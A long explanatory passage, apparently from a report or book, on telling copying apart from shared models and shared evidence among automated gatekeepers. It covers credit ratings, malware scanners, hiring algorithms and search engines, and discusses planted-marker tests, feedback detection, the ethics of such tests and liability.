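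A division of the American insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against losses on debt, much of it backed by mortgages. The contracts required more collateral if AIG's own credit rating fell. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, S&P, Moody's and Fitch all downgraded AIG. The company estimated that the division would need more than $20 billion for collateral and for payments on contracts that the other parties could now end. It could not raise the money, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

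AIG's contracts required it to post more collateral when its credit ratings fell, and a public loan ended the episode before those payments could lead to further downgrades. The downgrades were justified, since AIG had been losing money on mortgages and posting collateral for months, but they brought a large part of the payments forward to a single day. The agencies were all looking at the same failing company, so their near-simultaneous downgrades do not show that they copied each other.

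In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of the major economies, published principles for reducing reliance on credit ratings. The board asked authorities to remove ratings from laws and regulations wherever a suitable alternative exists, and asked banks and large investors to assess credit risk themselves. It also said that firms should not use rating changes as automatic triggers for large, sudden collateral calls.

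The principles target mechanical reliance on ratings and leave firms free to use ratings as one input among others. But producing independent assessments costs money, and small investors don't have the staff to do it. If they buy assessments from the same few suppliers as everyone else, the market has replaced one shared opinion with another. Collateral rules also have to be based on some number, and the obvious substitute for a rating is the market price. AIG's swaps already used both, and falling prices for the mortgage securities had led to collateral calls well before the downgrades. A contract that uses only the price avoids a sudden demand for collateral on the day of a downgrade, but its collateral calls can still force sales that lower the price again.

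## Telling copying apart from shared models and shared evidence

A rating agency that downgrades a failing company a few weeks after its rival may have followed the rival or just read the same accounts. The firms that blocked MahsaAlert may have copied one another's listings or been misled by the same planted evidence. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by counting how often gatekeepers agree and recording which moves first. Both methods narrow the possibilities, but neither can prove copying without further information.

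### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski calls the underlying difficulty the reflection problem. In his lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Watching for longer wouldn't help, but learning some optics would. For gatekeepers, the equivalent knowledge is who owns each product, which engines it licenses and which feeds it imports.

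The formal argument comes from a working paper, Manski (1991), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, in which each person's behaviour depends partly on the average behaviour of a group. A simplified version for scanners is

s = e + β·m

Here s is a scanner's score for a file, e is the score that its own evidence supports, m is the average score in its group, and β is the weight it gives to that average. If all the scanners have the same evidence, the average settles at

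m = e / (1 − β)

An average score of 80 could mean that the evidence supports 80 and the scanners don't read each other's verdicts (β = 0), that the evidence supports 40 and β is 0.5, or that it supports 20 and β is 0.75. To tell these cases apart, an observer who examines the file must also know how strongly the scanners' own tests respond to it.

Manski also proved that an observer who doesn't know which group each individual follows can't work it out from behaviour alone. If the groups are known, their influence can be estimated, but only when the members' own circumstances vary suitably within and between groups. These results apply to data on behaviour, and Manski lists two other sources of evidence: controlled experiments and people's statements about why they act as they do. Kaspersky's planting of false labels was a controlled experiment.

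### Counting unanimous rejections

The simplest test compares the observed amount of agreement with the amount that independent decisions would produce. Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants, and 1,000 people apply to all three. If the decisions are independent, all three employers reject 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 of the applicants, or 64 people. A much higher number means that something connects the decisions, but several different connections would produce the same excess:

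| How the employers decide | Applicants rejected by all three |
|---|---|
| Independently | 64 |
| The second and third each copy the first employer's verdict on 43% of applicants | about 170 |
| All three use one shared model for 32% of applicants | about 170 |
| Half of the applicants are weak, and each employer separately rejects 70% of the weak and 10% of the strong | about 170 |

In the last row, no employer reads another's verdict or shares its model. Their decisions match more often than they would by chance only because each can partly tell weak applicants from strong ones. The test therefore detects that the decisions are related but can't identify the cause.

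### One vendor and 156 employers

The largest application of this test is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games, which measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers did not see the employers' final decisions, but they count these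 applications as rejected because a position received 2,404 applications on average, too many to review by hand.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected by all four positions and about 1 in 6,000 by all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounts for the rejection rate at each position people applied to. For every number of applications, the observed share of people rejected everywhere they applied was above this baseline.

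The figure for ten applications is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere. People who find a job also stop applying, so those who apply ten times may include an unusually large share of people employers keep rejecting. The evidence for four applications is firmer because 35,712 people submitted exactly four.

A simulation avoids the second problem. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random, and pymetrics ran their stored game results through its models. Among the 939 people and 495 models with usable results, every person was recommended by at least 52 models. The researchers then drew models at random from those a person might plausibly have encountered, based on where similar applicants had applied. A person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

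This is evidence of monoculture, not of gatekeepers reading each other. Each model scored applicants on their games and received no other model's recommendation, so no verdict spread between employers or returned to its source. A loop could arise if a client hired people its model had recommended and pymetrics later retrained the model on them, but the study does not examine this.

In the strictest form of monoculture, different employers use the same model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that shared a model. Most of the excess therefore came from different models with a lot in common. All of them used the same 12 core games, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days, so one poor set of results could affect almost a year of applications.

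### The comparison without a shared vendor

To see whether ordinary hiring produces the same excess, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Those researchers had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies between October 2019 and April 2021 and recorded which ones led to a callback. Some of the companies probably used screening software, but they are unlikely to have relied on a single vendor. The table shows how often an applicant received no callbacks:

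| Number of applications | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The differences are no larger than chance would produce, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing to employers. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, which makes some likely to fail in many places even if every employer judges them separately. The experiment confirms that the baseline works when decisions are independent. But it removed most of the differences between applicants along with the shared vendor, so it can't show how much each contributed to the excess at pymetrics. The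 fictional applicants also sought only entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics data include senior roles and applicants from many countries.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the work. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in an interview by Matty Smith (2026, *Q&A*) that the paper contains "no causal evidence". Bana advised employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare, which would supply the missing measure.

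### Racial disparities that the averages hid

The study also tested for adverse impact, a standard US regulators use to decide whether a hiring process deserves investigation. A position shows adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people, 53.3% from Asian people, 56.8% from Hispanic people and 58.3% from White people. None of these gaps is close to the threshold, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported the same result.

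US guidelines apply the standard to each job separately, however, and an average over many jobs can hide opposite disparities. If a vendor's models recommended mostly women for nursing jobs and mostly men for jobs as doctors, the overall rates could be equal. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position, they found adverse impact mainly against two groups:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
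|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Members of the group who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| The group's applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Hispanic and White applicants each faced adverse impact at fewer than 1% of positions. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 did, so they expect they missed some cases.

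These results appeared even though the games never asked for a name or race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures how much risk players accept by having them pump up balloons, and a person's finances may affect their attitude to risk. If Bana is right, a shared set of games could carry the same disparity to many employers. Adverse impact does not establish illegal discrimination, but unlike the result on repeated rejection, it doesn't depend on knowing how good the applicants were.

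### Exclusion from many employers at once

The theory behind the study comes from Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021). They proved that employers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone. A second employer that uses its own method can hire good candidates the first one overlooked, but it will overlook them too if it uses the same algorithm.

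Suppose two employers use separate methods, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, 4% of good applicants are rejected by both employers. If the employers then switch to one shared algorithm that wrongly rejects 15%, each makes fewer mistakes, but the share of good applicants rejected by both rises to 15%.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision by a single algorithm is not usually of special moral concern. The concern arises when the same algorithm, or several algorithms based on the same data, arbitrarily excludes a person from a broad range of opportunities. Someone rejected for no good reason by one employer can try another, but that helps little if the next employer's filter has the same quirk.

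Accurate filters should agree. Every airline should reject a pilot without a licence, and making some airlines less careful just to vary their decisions would be absurd. The argument from monoculture therefore applies only to mistaken or arbitrary rejections, and the pymetrics data don't show how many rejections were of that kind. The simulation partly addresses this, because every sampled applicant suited at least some of the models. But those models covered many kinds of work, and a person can be a poor candidate for all the jobs they want.

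### Looking only at errors

A better test avoids this objection by counting agreement only on cases where the right answer is known. In the earlier table, each employer separately rejected 10% of the 500 strong applicants. If their errors are independent, all three are expected to reject one strong applicant in 1,000, which is fewer than one of the 500. If they share a model and so make the same errors, all three reject the same 50. Real differences between applicants can't explain that gap, because everyone in this group is strong.

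Employers rarely have such a group, since they don't see how rejected applicants would have performed. Malware researchers can create one by making files that they know to be harmless. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, did this by making 80 new versions of two simple programs, one that sorted data and one that edited text. They used commercial obfuscation tools, which scramble code so that others can't easily read it. Malware authors use these tools to avoid detection, but honest companies also use them to protect their software from copying.

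About three quarters of the scanners on VirusTotal flagged at least one of the 80 harmless obfuscated programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The scanners hardly ever flagged 156 other harmless programs that weren't obfuscated. Copying is an unlikely explanation for the errors, because VirusTotal had never seen the obfuscated files before and the error rates were similar on the first and last days of the test. Zhu and colleagues think many scanners treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware.

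These errors came from a shared shortcut, which doesn't require a shared engine. In Smith's interview, Creel, who also took part in the pymetrics study, described this weaker form of monoculture as algorithms made in similar ways from similar data. A test based on errors excludes cases where systems agree because they are correct, but it can't by itself distinguish copying from a common engine or a common shortcut.

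### Which scanner moves first

Copying takes time, so a copied verdict should appear after the original. In the same study, Zhu and colleagues followed 14,423 Windows program files first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one scanner that day. The team had VirusTotal rescan every file daily until 30 September 2019 and recorded the verdicts of 65 scanners. Those verdicts changed about 2.6 million times.

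To measure how one scanner might influence another, the team calculated

p = (changes by scanner i that scanner j repeats within seven days) / (all changes by scanner i)

A repeat means that a second scanner changes its verdict on the same file in the same way. If scanner A changes its verdict on 200 files from harmless to malicious, and scanner B does the same for 80 of them during the following week, A's influence score on B is 0.4. The team calculated separate scores for changes from malicious to harmless.

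Four scanners, AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure, appeared to follow many of the others. No scanner strongly influenced all the rest, although Ikarus had the largest total influence on new flags. The team also counted cases where a scanner changed its verdict to match one that another had already held for a week, and these links were generally weaker. When scanners cleared a file, they were more likely to do so soon after others had cleared it than in response to scanners that had always labeled it harmless. If this pattern reflects copying, scanners respond more to a recent correction than to a long-standing disagreement.

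The score does not correct for coincidence, though, which matters for scanners that change their verdicts often. Suppose scanner B switches its verdict on a file every four days without reading other scanners' verdicts. It then flags the file anew every eight days, so it will repeat about seven out of eight of A's new flags within a week, for a score of about 0.88. AegisLab made more changes than any other scanner in the study, 14% of the total, and F-Secure came second. Their high scores may partly reflect this instability. About two thirds of all changes were part of brief switches that reversed the next day, and many of the rest followed routine software updates.

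A fairer version of the test would compare each score with the score B would get if its changes fell on random days. It would also need more frequent scans. With one scan per day, a scanner that copies another within an hour appears to act at the same time, so the test misses some of the fastest copying.

### Why a later verdict need not be a copy

Even a regular delay can have a cause other than copying. Suppose a company improves its detection engine on Monday, and a second company that licenses the engine installs the update on Thursday. The second product will then repeat the first one's changes three days later without seeing its verdicts. A delay can also appear between two unrelated scanners if one is slower to import the same outside blocklist or to examine the same file. Zhu and colleagues caution that their scores do not necessarily mean one scanner copies another.

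When the team repeated the measurement for 46 days on 2,071 Android apps, several scanners that had seemed to follow others on Windows files now seemed to lead. A company that simply copied its competitors would probably follow them on both kinds of file. The reversal fits better with each scanner specialising in certain kinds of file and taking longer over others.

To look for shared engines, the team grouped scanners whose verdicts changed in nearly the same way over time. Under the strictest grouping, 16 of the 65 scanners fell into five clusters:

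| Scanners in the cluster | Known connection |
|---|---|
| BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, ESET-NOD32, GData, MicroWorld-eScan | Some share an engine |
| Microsoft, McAfee, McAfee-GW-Edition, Cyren | The two McAfee products have one owner |
| Kaspersky, ZoneAlarm | ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine |
| AVG, Avast | The companies merged in 2016 |
| K7AntiVirus, K7GW | One owner |

In the largest cluster, any two scanners had almost identical records on an average of 98% of the files. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because many of the files were only ever flagged by a few scanners. Stronger evidence of a shared engine comes from one file on which five of the six scanners changed their verdicts back and forth on the same days for months. Independent analysis or delayed copying would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but a shared engine would. *MalDICT* (2023), a study of malware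 labels, counts 11 products that use BitDefender's engine to some degree, often together with their own technology.

The second cluster is harder to explain. Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren were separate companies, and Zhu and colleagues don't say why the three gave similar verdicts. The companies may have exchanged data, licensed something in common or reacted to the same files in the same way.

### Comparing the details of a verdict

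Researchers can learn more from verdicts that contain more than a yes or no. In *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports*, Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2022) analysed the verdicts of 95 scanners on 1.577 billion web addresses from July 2019 to January 2022. A scanner that flags an address usually also names the type of attack, such as phishing or malware.

Among scanners that detected phishing sites, 27% were highly correlated with another scanner in which addresses they flagged, but only 3% in the type of threat they named. Choo and colleagues suggest that scanners which flag the same addresses but describe them differently may be using independent methods, so their agreement is stronger evidence. They recommend giving agreement less weight when the descriptions also match.

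This is sensible but not decisive, because a scanner could import another's flag and add its own description, which would make a copy look independent. Two scanners that correctly identify a phishing page will both label it phishing, even if neither copied the other. A shared mistake, such as the wrong name Bredolab in Panda's log, is much better evidence of a connection than a shared correct description.

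The team also compared which scanners detected sites first. Webroot and alphaMountain.ai had similar patterns of verdicts on phishing sites, and Webroot always came first. The team found such patterns with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two records to see whether they have the same shape at different speeds. This method can match a copy to its original after a delay, but it also matches two products that receive the same update on different days. As in the Android test, the leading scanners varied by task. OpenPhish, PhishLabs and Netcraft were among the earliest to detect phishing sites, while Kaspersky, Fortinet and Webroot were among the earliest to detect addresses that spread malware.

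### How much agreement do known links explain?

Subtracting the agreement due to copying, shared owners and shared engines would show how much agreement has other causes. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) attempted this in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, using 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016. They calculated how often each pair of 93 scanners agreed, then approximated these rates with a sum of products, each multiplying one number for the first scanner by one for the second. They interpret the products as direct links between scanners. The products accounted for about 61% of the agreement on whether files were malicious, and they conclude that direct links explain less of the agreement than people in the industry had believed.

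The method does not separate copying from shared ownership or licensing. It can also find links where none exist. If two scanners independently flag shares p and q of all files, they agree with probability

p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

This is a sum of two products of the kind that the method counts as direct links. For example, two scanners that flag 90% and 80% of files agree 74% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The 61% is therefore not an estimate of how much agreement comes from copying, and it could be too high even as an estimate of all direct links together.

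The finding that the relationships change quickly is sounder. Between February and August 2014, one measure of how closely AegisLab moved with the main group of scanners fell from 0.58 to 0.15, then rose to 0.72. A list of related scanners can be out of date within months, and the clusters from 2018 and 2019 may no longer exist.

Anyone who only wants to count flags doesn't need to know whether scanners copy each other or share an engine, because the remedy for double counting is the same. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating closely related scanners as redundant votes and giving them less weight. Researchers often ignored double counting. Of 93 papers that described how they used VirusTotal's verdicts, 82 counted flags against a threshold, and 50 of those accepted a single flag as proof that a file was malicious.

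Choo and colleagues tested a method that takes such relationships into account. They grouped similar scanners, then trained a model to decide whether a malicious address was used for phishing or for spreading malware. The model was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a simple majority vote. Unlike the vote, it also used information about the address and its registration, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from correcting for related scanners.

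## Tracing a verdict with planted markers

Counting agreements and timing changes can't rule out that two gatekeepers examined the same case independently. An investigator can rule this out by planting a harmless item in one system, made so arbitrary that independent discovery is practically impossible, and then looking for it in others. If it turns up, it must have come from the first system, directly or through intermediaries. Kaspersky and Dr.Web used a similar method, but several scanners could have misjudged their files independently.

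### Google's made-up searches

In 2010 Google's engineers began to suspect that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was using Google's results. A search ranking is a judgment that another system can copy, although it doesn't decide who gets through. The suspicion started with the misspelled query "torsoraphy". Google corrected it to "tarsorrhaphy", a kind of eyelid surgery, and listed a Wikipedia page first. Bing listed the same page first without correcting the spelling. In October, Google also noticed that the two engines' top results matched more often than before. That could have meant that Bing was copying or that it was improving.

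Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* describes the test that followed. Google wrote temporary code that put an unrelated page at the top of its results for each of about 100 made-up searches, such as "hiybbprqag". Before the test, these searches had returned nothing, or a few poor matches, on either engine. From 17 December, about 20 engineers ran the searches at home in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, with the Bing toolbar on, and clicked the top results. By 31 December some of the planted pages were appearing on Bing, and they eventually appeared for seven to nine of the searches. A search for "hiybbprqag" brought up a page about seating at a Los Angeles theatre. Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's ranking, compared the planted results to "marked bills in a bank", in a post quoted in CBS News' *"Hiybbprqag?" How Google Tripped Up Microsoft*.

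Microsoft replied twice. In Bing's *Thoughts on search quality* (2011), Harry Shum called the test a "spy-novelesque stunt". He said Bing used more than 1,000 signals, and that clicks by customers who had agreed to share their browsing data were a small part of them. The next day, in Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011), Yusuf Mehdi denied that Bing copied any competitor's results and accused Google of click fraud, the use of false clicks to manipulate rankings.

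The companies disagreed mainly about whether to call this copying. By Microsoft's account, Bing could have inferred from the engineers' clicks that people who searched for "hiybbprqag" wanted the theatre page, and it had almost no other information about the word. The test is therefore strong evidence that Google's rankings could reach Bing through users' clicks, but much weaker evidence about ordinary searches, for which Bing had plenty of other signals. Google's Matt Cutts wrote in *My thoughts on this week's debate* that he did not believe Bing was "purely piggybacking Google". Google could have tested whether clicks were the route by telling its engineers to leave half of the planted results unclicked. If Bing had shown those pages too, the engineers' clicks could not have been the explanation.

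Google could not explain why more than 90 of the planted results never appeared on Bing. A channel can exist even if a marker fails to reappear. If each search had an independent 8% chance of success, a test with only ten searches would have found nothing about 43% of the time. Google tested only for influence from its own results to Bing's, so its test could not have revealed a loop.

### Markers in AI search

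People have since used the same trick on AI systems that answer questions from the web. In July 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2025), Abhishek Iyer put a nonsense word on a new page and notified only Google about the page. ChatGPT's answers reflected the page almost immediately after Google indexed it. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT is using Google Search, multiple tests suggest* describes similar results from other testers.

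The following month, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025) relayed a news report that OpenAI had been buying some Google results from SerpApi, a company that scrapes them. If that is how the nonsense word reached ChatGPT, the marker showed where the information started and ended but not the company in between. Gatekeepers can have intermediaries too, so a firm that stops taking a scanner's verdicts directly may still receive them through an aggregator.

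The discussion site Reddit cited a planted marker in a lawsuit. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses the AI search company Perplexity, SerpApi and two other firms of getting around the technical barriers that protect Reddit's content. Reddit says it created a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained the post within hours. PPC Land quotes Perplexity as responding that it does not train AI models on content. However, a system can display a post without training on it. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court has let most of the copyright-law claims against Perplexity and SerpApi proceed. The court has so far asked only whether the claims were plausible, so the test result is still an allegation.

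### Programs that record their own path

The largest of these tests, reported in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026), followed files through the security industry. The researchers submitted harmless programs to 30 vendors, including antivirus firms, sandbox services and platforms that share threat information. Each program imitated a keylogger, which records what a user types, but neither stored nor sent any keystrokes.

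When a vendor ran the program, it contacted a web address that no other run would use. The address contained a random code for that run and a scrambled description of the machine. The program also left a modified copy of itself on the machine without starting it. If the vendor passed the copy on and someone ran it, the copy contacted a new address that included the codes of all earlier runs. In simplified form, a file that vendor A shares with vendor B, and that later comes back to A, leaves this trail:

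| Event | Address contacted |
|---|---|
| A runs the original program | a1 |
| B runs the copy left on A's machine | b1-a1 |
| A runs the copy left on B's machine | a2-b1-a1 |

The team owned the domains, so its servers recorded every contact. A marking in each message let the team distinguish real runs of the program from visits by systems that had only received the address. To identify who was running a file, the team used vendors' published reports, its own analysis of the machines and networks, and software that grouped similar machines.

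Vendors analysed 20 of the 30 programs, nearly always starting within half an hour, but only 17% of vendors shared what they had extracted. Four central "nexus" vendors collected material and passed much of it on. Files sent to one of them later ran on 37 other groups of machines, each probably belonging to a single vendor. Most other vendors received material without sharing any, so an error at a nexus vendor could reach far more gatekeepers than an error at a typical antivirus firm.

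Sharing was slow compared with analysis. One central vendor took about an hour to pass material on. An antivirus firm took about two days to send its files to a central vendor, and that transfer set off a burst of new runs elsewhere. Such delays added as much as 20% to the time before someone blocked or suspended an address. About half of all runs took place more than three days after submission, which Galloway and colleagues attribute mainly to files that circulated back to the central vendors.

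These returns are evidence that files do travel in a loop. They also suggest how double counting could begin. Each copy differs from its parent, and the researchers found that the link between the two often gets lost as files move between vendors. A vendor could therefore mistake a descendant of its own sample for a new discovery. The experiment did not test whether any vendor did so, or whether a returning file ever changed a verdict.

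An address can also spread widely among gatekeepers without all of them flagging it. In the most extreme cases, systems looked up a single marked address more than 100 times a day during its first week. On average, 27.5 vendors on VirusTotal flagged the program as malicious, but only about three flagged the web address and about one flagged its domain.

In one case, a program submitted to a threat-sharing platform passed between vendors, and a blocklist added the domain that the program contacted. The researchers' domain registrar then suspended the domain, publicly citing the blocklist as its reason. Here one organisation's verdict did affect another's decision, although the influence was one-way. The domain had done no harm, but the program was designed to look suspicious, so the listing is weak evidence about how often this happens to ordinary sites.

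### Withholding verdicts at random

To find out whether a verdict changes other verdicts, an investigator can withhold some of them. Suppose scanner A flags 2,000 new websites. It continues to block all of them for its own customers but sends only a randomly chosen half to other gatekeepers. A week later, the results might be:

| | Verdicts shared | Verdicts withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 1,000 | 1,000 |
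| Listed by gatekeeper B | 600 | 450 |
| A's average score at the start | 80 | 80 |
| A's average score after a week | 84 | 80 |

Random selection makes the two groups alike except that A shared its verdicts on only one of them. B listed 45% of the sites whose verdicts A withheld and 60% of those whose verdicts A shared, so sharing caused B to list about 150 more sites. If B had agreed with A only because both licensed the same detection engine, it would have listed both groups equally often. The last row tests for a loop. A's scores rose only for the sites whose verdicts it had shared, so those verdicts must have come back to it in some form. The comparison also detects indirect routes, such as the bakery's lost card payments.

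The closest known study uses small random changes instead of withholding. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, point out that large systems may depend on a model so heavily that nobody knows how they should behave without it. They therefore propose adding a little random noise to each score before publishing it, then checking whether the model's later scores follow the noise. In the simplest case,

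β = covariance(later score, noise) / variance(noise)

If adding one point today raises the next score by a quarter of a point on average, β is 0.25. β is the loop gain when one round of scoring corresponds to one trip around the loop. The noise comes from a random number generator, so it can affect later scores only through other systems or people that responded to the published scores.

Detecting a weak loop takes many cases. In the simplest version of the method, the standard error of β is the natural standard deviation of the later scores divided by the product of the noise's standard deviation and the square root of the number of cases. If the scores have a natural standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has one of 2, the standard error with 1,000 cases is 0.16, too large to distinguish a gain of 0.1 from zero. The same gain would be obvious with 100,000 cases, which reduce the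 standard error to 0.016. Wager and colleagues remove some of the natural variation by first predicting each later score from the earlier one.

The researchers wanted an early warning system for a search-engine model that was about to be connected more closely to other models. In a pilot study, they used about half a dozen rules to add artificial feedback to historical records, and their method recovered the feedback's approximate shape. This shows that the calculation can work on realistic data, but they did not look for feedback in a live system or between companies.

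*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) illustrates the problem with an example of two teams at one company. One team's model estimates whether a search is commercial, partly from the price advertisers pay per click. A second team uses the estimate to fetch more advertisements for commercial searches. The extra competition raises the price, which in turn raises the model's estimate that the search is commercial. By adding noise to the estimates it publishes, the first team could detect this loop and "rogue" uses of its model, but only uses that affect the model's inputs.

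The noise makes the published scores less accurate. In a simulation of 52 weekly rounds with a gain of 0.3, the statisticians used the noise to estimate the feedback, then subtracted that estimate from each new prediction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left the corrections unsteady, while 1.3 made the predictions poor from the start. A value of 0.7 was about right. A gatekeeper that publishes only "listed" or "clear" can't change its verdicts by small amounts, so it would have to withhold or delay some of them.

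### Origin labels and replays

Random withholding measures average influence, but the owner of a blocked website wants to know what happened to that site. An origin label could help. Each verdict would carry a reference to the examination that produced it, along with the references of any verdicts the gatekeeper had read. If a payment firm's refusal reached the bakery's scanner with the scanner's own Monday flag among its origins, the scanner could detect the loop and avoid counting that flag as new evidence. Tracking message origins in sensor networks works on the same principle.

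The trail in Galloway and colleagues' programs works as an origin label for files, and they recommend that vendors include such histories in their detection processes. Labels on verdicts would work only if every gatekeeper passed them on. A single firm that strips them makes a copied verdict look original, and firms may want to do so because labels reveal their suppliers. If a model was trained on other firms' verdicts, its operator also can't tell which of them influenced a particular decision. Labels would also miss indirect effects, such as a credit scorer's response to the bakery's lost income.

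A replay requires less cooperation. A gatekeeper reruns a past decision with the same software and evidence, but without any outside verdicts. If it blocks anything that scores above 70, and a domain that originally scored 85 scores 30 in the replay, the block depended on the outside verdicts. Removing only the verdicts that descended from the gatekeeper's own earlier flag would test for a loop, but the gatekeeper would need origin labels to identify them.

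If the companies that blocked MahsaAlert replayed their decisions, the results could show which companies had relied on the planted malware and which had relied on other firms' listings. Outsiders have no such replays for MahsaAlert or MeetingTV. A replay works only if the firm saved its inputs as they were at the time, including the version of each feed, because a blocklist downloaded today may already reflect the effects of the original decision. A replay also does not remove any influence that reached the model through its training data.

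### The ethics of planting

Mehdi's complaint about click fraud has some merit, because Google's engineers deliberately fed misleading behaviour into a competitor's system, as spammers do. But the test probably did almost no harm to Bing's users. Google chose search terms that hardly anyone would type, and a safeguard would have removed the planted page from Google's results if a test search had become even slightly popular. Google also said it would delete the code afterwards.

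A false verdict about a real website would be much harder to justify. Once other gatekeepers copy it, the tester can't be sure of removing it, and the site's owner suffers the harm. The attack on MahsaAlert used the same basic technique as these experiments, planting evidence and letting automated systems spread it, but the domain belonged to the victim. Testers should therefore use only their own files and domains. Even an invented merchant in a database like MATCH could cause trouble for a real business with a similar-sounding name.

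Galloway and colleagues took several precautions. Each program displayed a message for any analyst who opened it, and both the programs and their network messages included an opt-out link. Copying stopped after five generations, and the 90 programs in their three experiments produced only 1,827 runs. Afterwards they contacted all 30 vendors, and 17 acknowledged the message. They also advise researchers to set an end date, take down their servers, and warn the industry about test files that resemble real malware, which might otherwise contaminate later studies.

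Disclosing a test can spoil it if the recipient then treats the marked item differently. That was a minor problem for a study of automated systems, but it matters more when people review the cases. The noise method relies on secrecy, since readers who could obtain the original scores would use those instead. A firm could tell its customers in general terms that it runs such tests without saying which scores it altered. Random withholding may leave other gatekeepers' users exposed to a real threat. A short delay for low-risk cases would be easier to justify than withholding a verdict on an active bank-fraud site.

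### What an outside auditor would need

Galloway and colleagues learned a lot without special access because their programs reported back whenever someone ran them. Verdicts don't do this, so the researchers had to check public blocklists and databases, plus one commercial feed they had under contract. They left out a service whose rules prohibit probing and others that required a paid licence or a vetted trial. Paid sandboxes usually analyse files in private, so they may share less than the free ones in the study. The researchers also anonymised the vendors in their results, partly to protect private sharing arrangements, so a website owner can't use the study to find out which firms to contact.

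To trace a verdict, an auditor would need dated records from each gatekeeper showing what it decided, which outside verdicts it had received by then, and which version of its software it was using. No single firm's records contain the whole path, so the auditor would need records from several firms, with timestamps and case numbers that can be matched. To replay a decision, the auditor would also need the stored inputs and a way to run the old software. Firms could keep that software on their own computers and let the auditor submit cases, which would protect trade secrets but require some check that the software was the version in use at the time.

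The noise test requires the least access. A firm can run it on its own gatekeeper's scores without knowing who reads them, and an auditor could check the result from three columns of data: the original score, the noise, and the later score. This would show whether the firm's verdicts were coming back to it and how strongly, but the auditor would still need other firms' records to find out which route they took.

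## Who is responsible

An auditor with records from every firm could reconstruct how the bakery's false flag spread, but that wouldn't establish who should pay for the lost sales, and no general law does. American and European rules on credit agencies and some hiring tools mostly give rights to individuals, so they largely don't cover a false malware verdict on a company's website. In the United States, another law protects the firms that block the site.

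Up to four kinds of firm can contribute to the harm from a wrong verdict: the firm that first issues it, an aggregator that passes it on, a firm that acts on it, and a vendor whose model one of the others uses.

### The first issuer

The first issuer examined the case, so it knows how strong its evidence was, and it can withdraw the verdict. But it often doesn't know who has copied the verdict. The Dutch tax authority, for example, lost track of the fraud entries that its staff exported.

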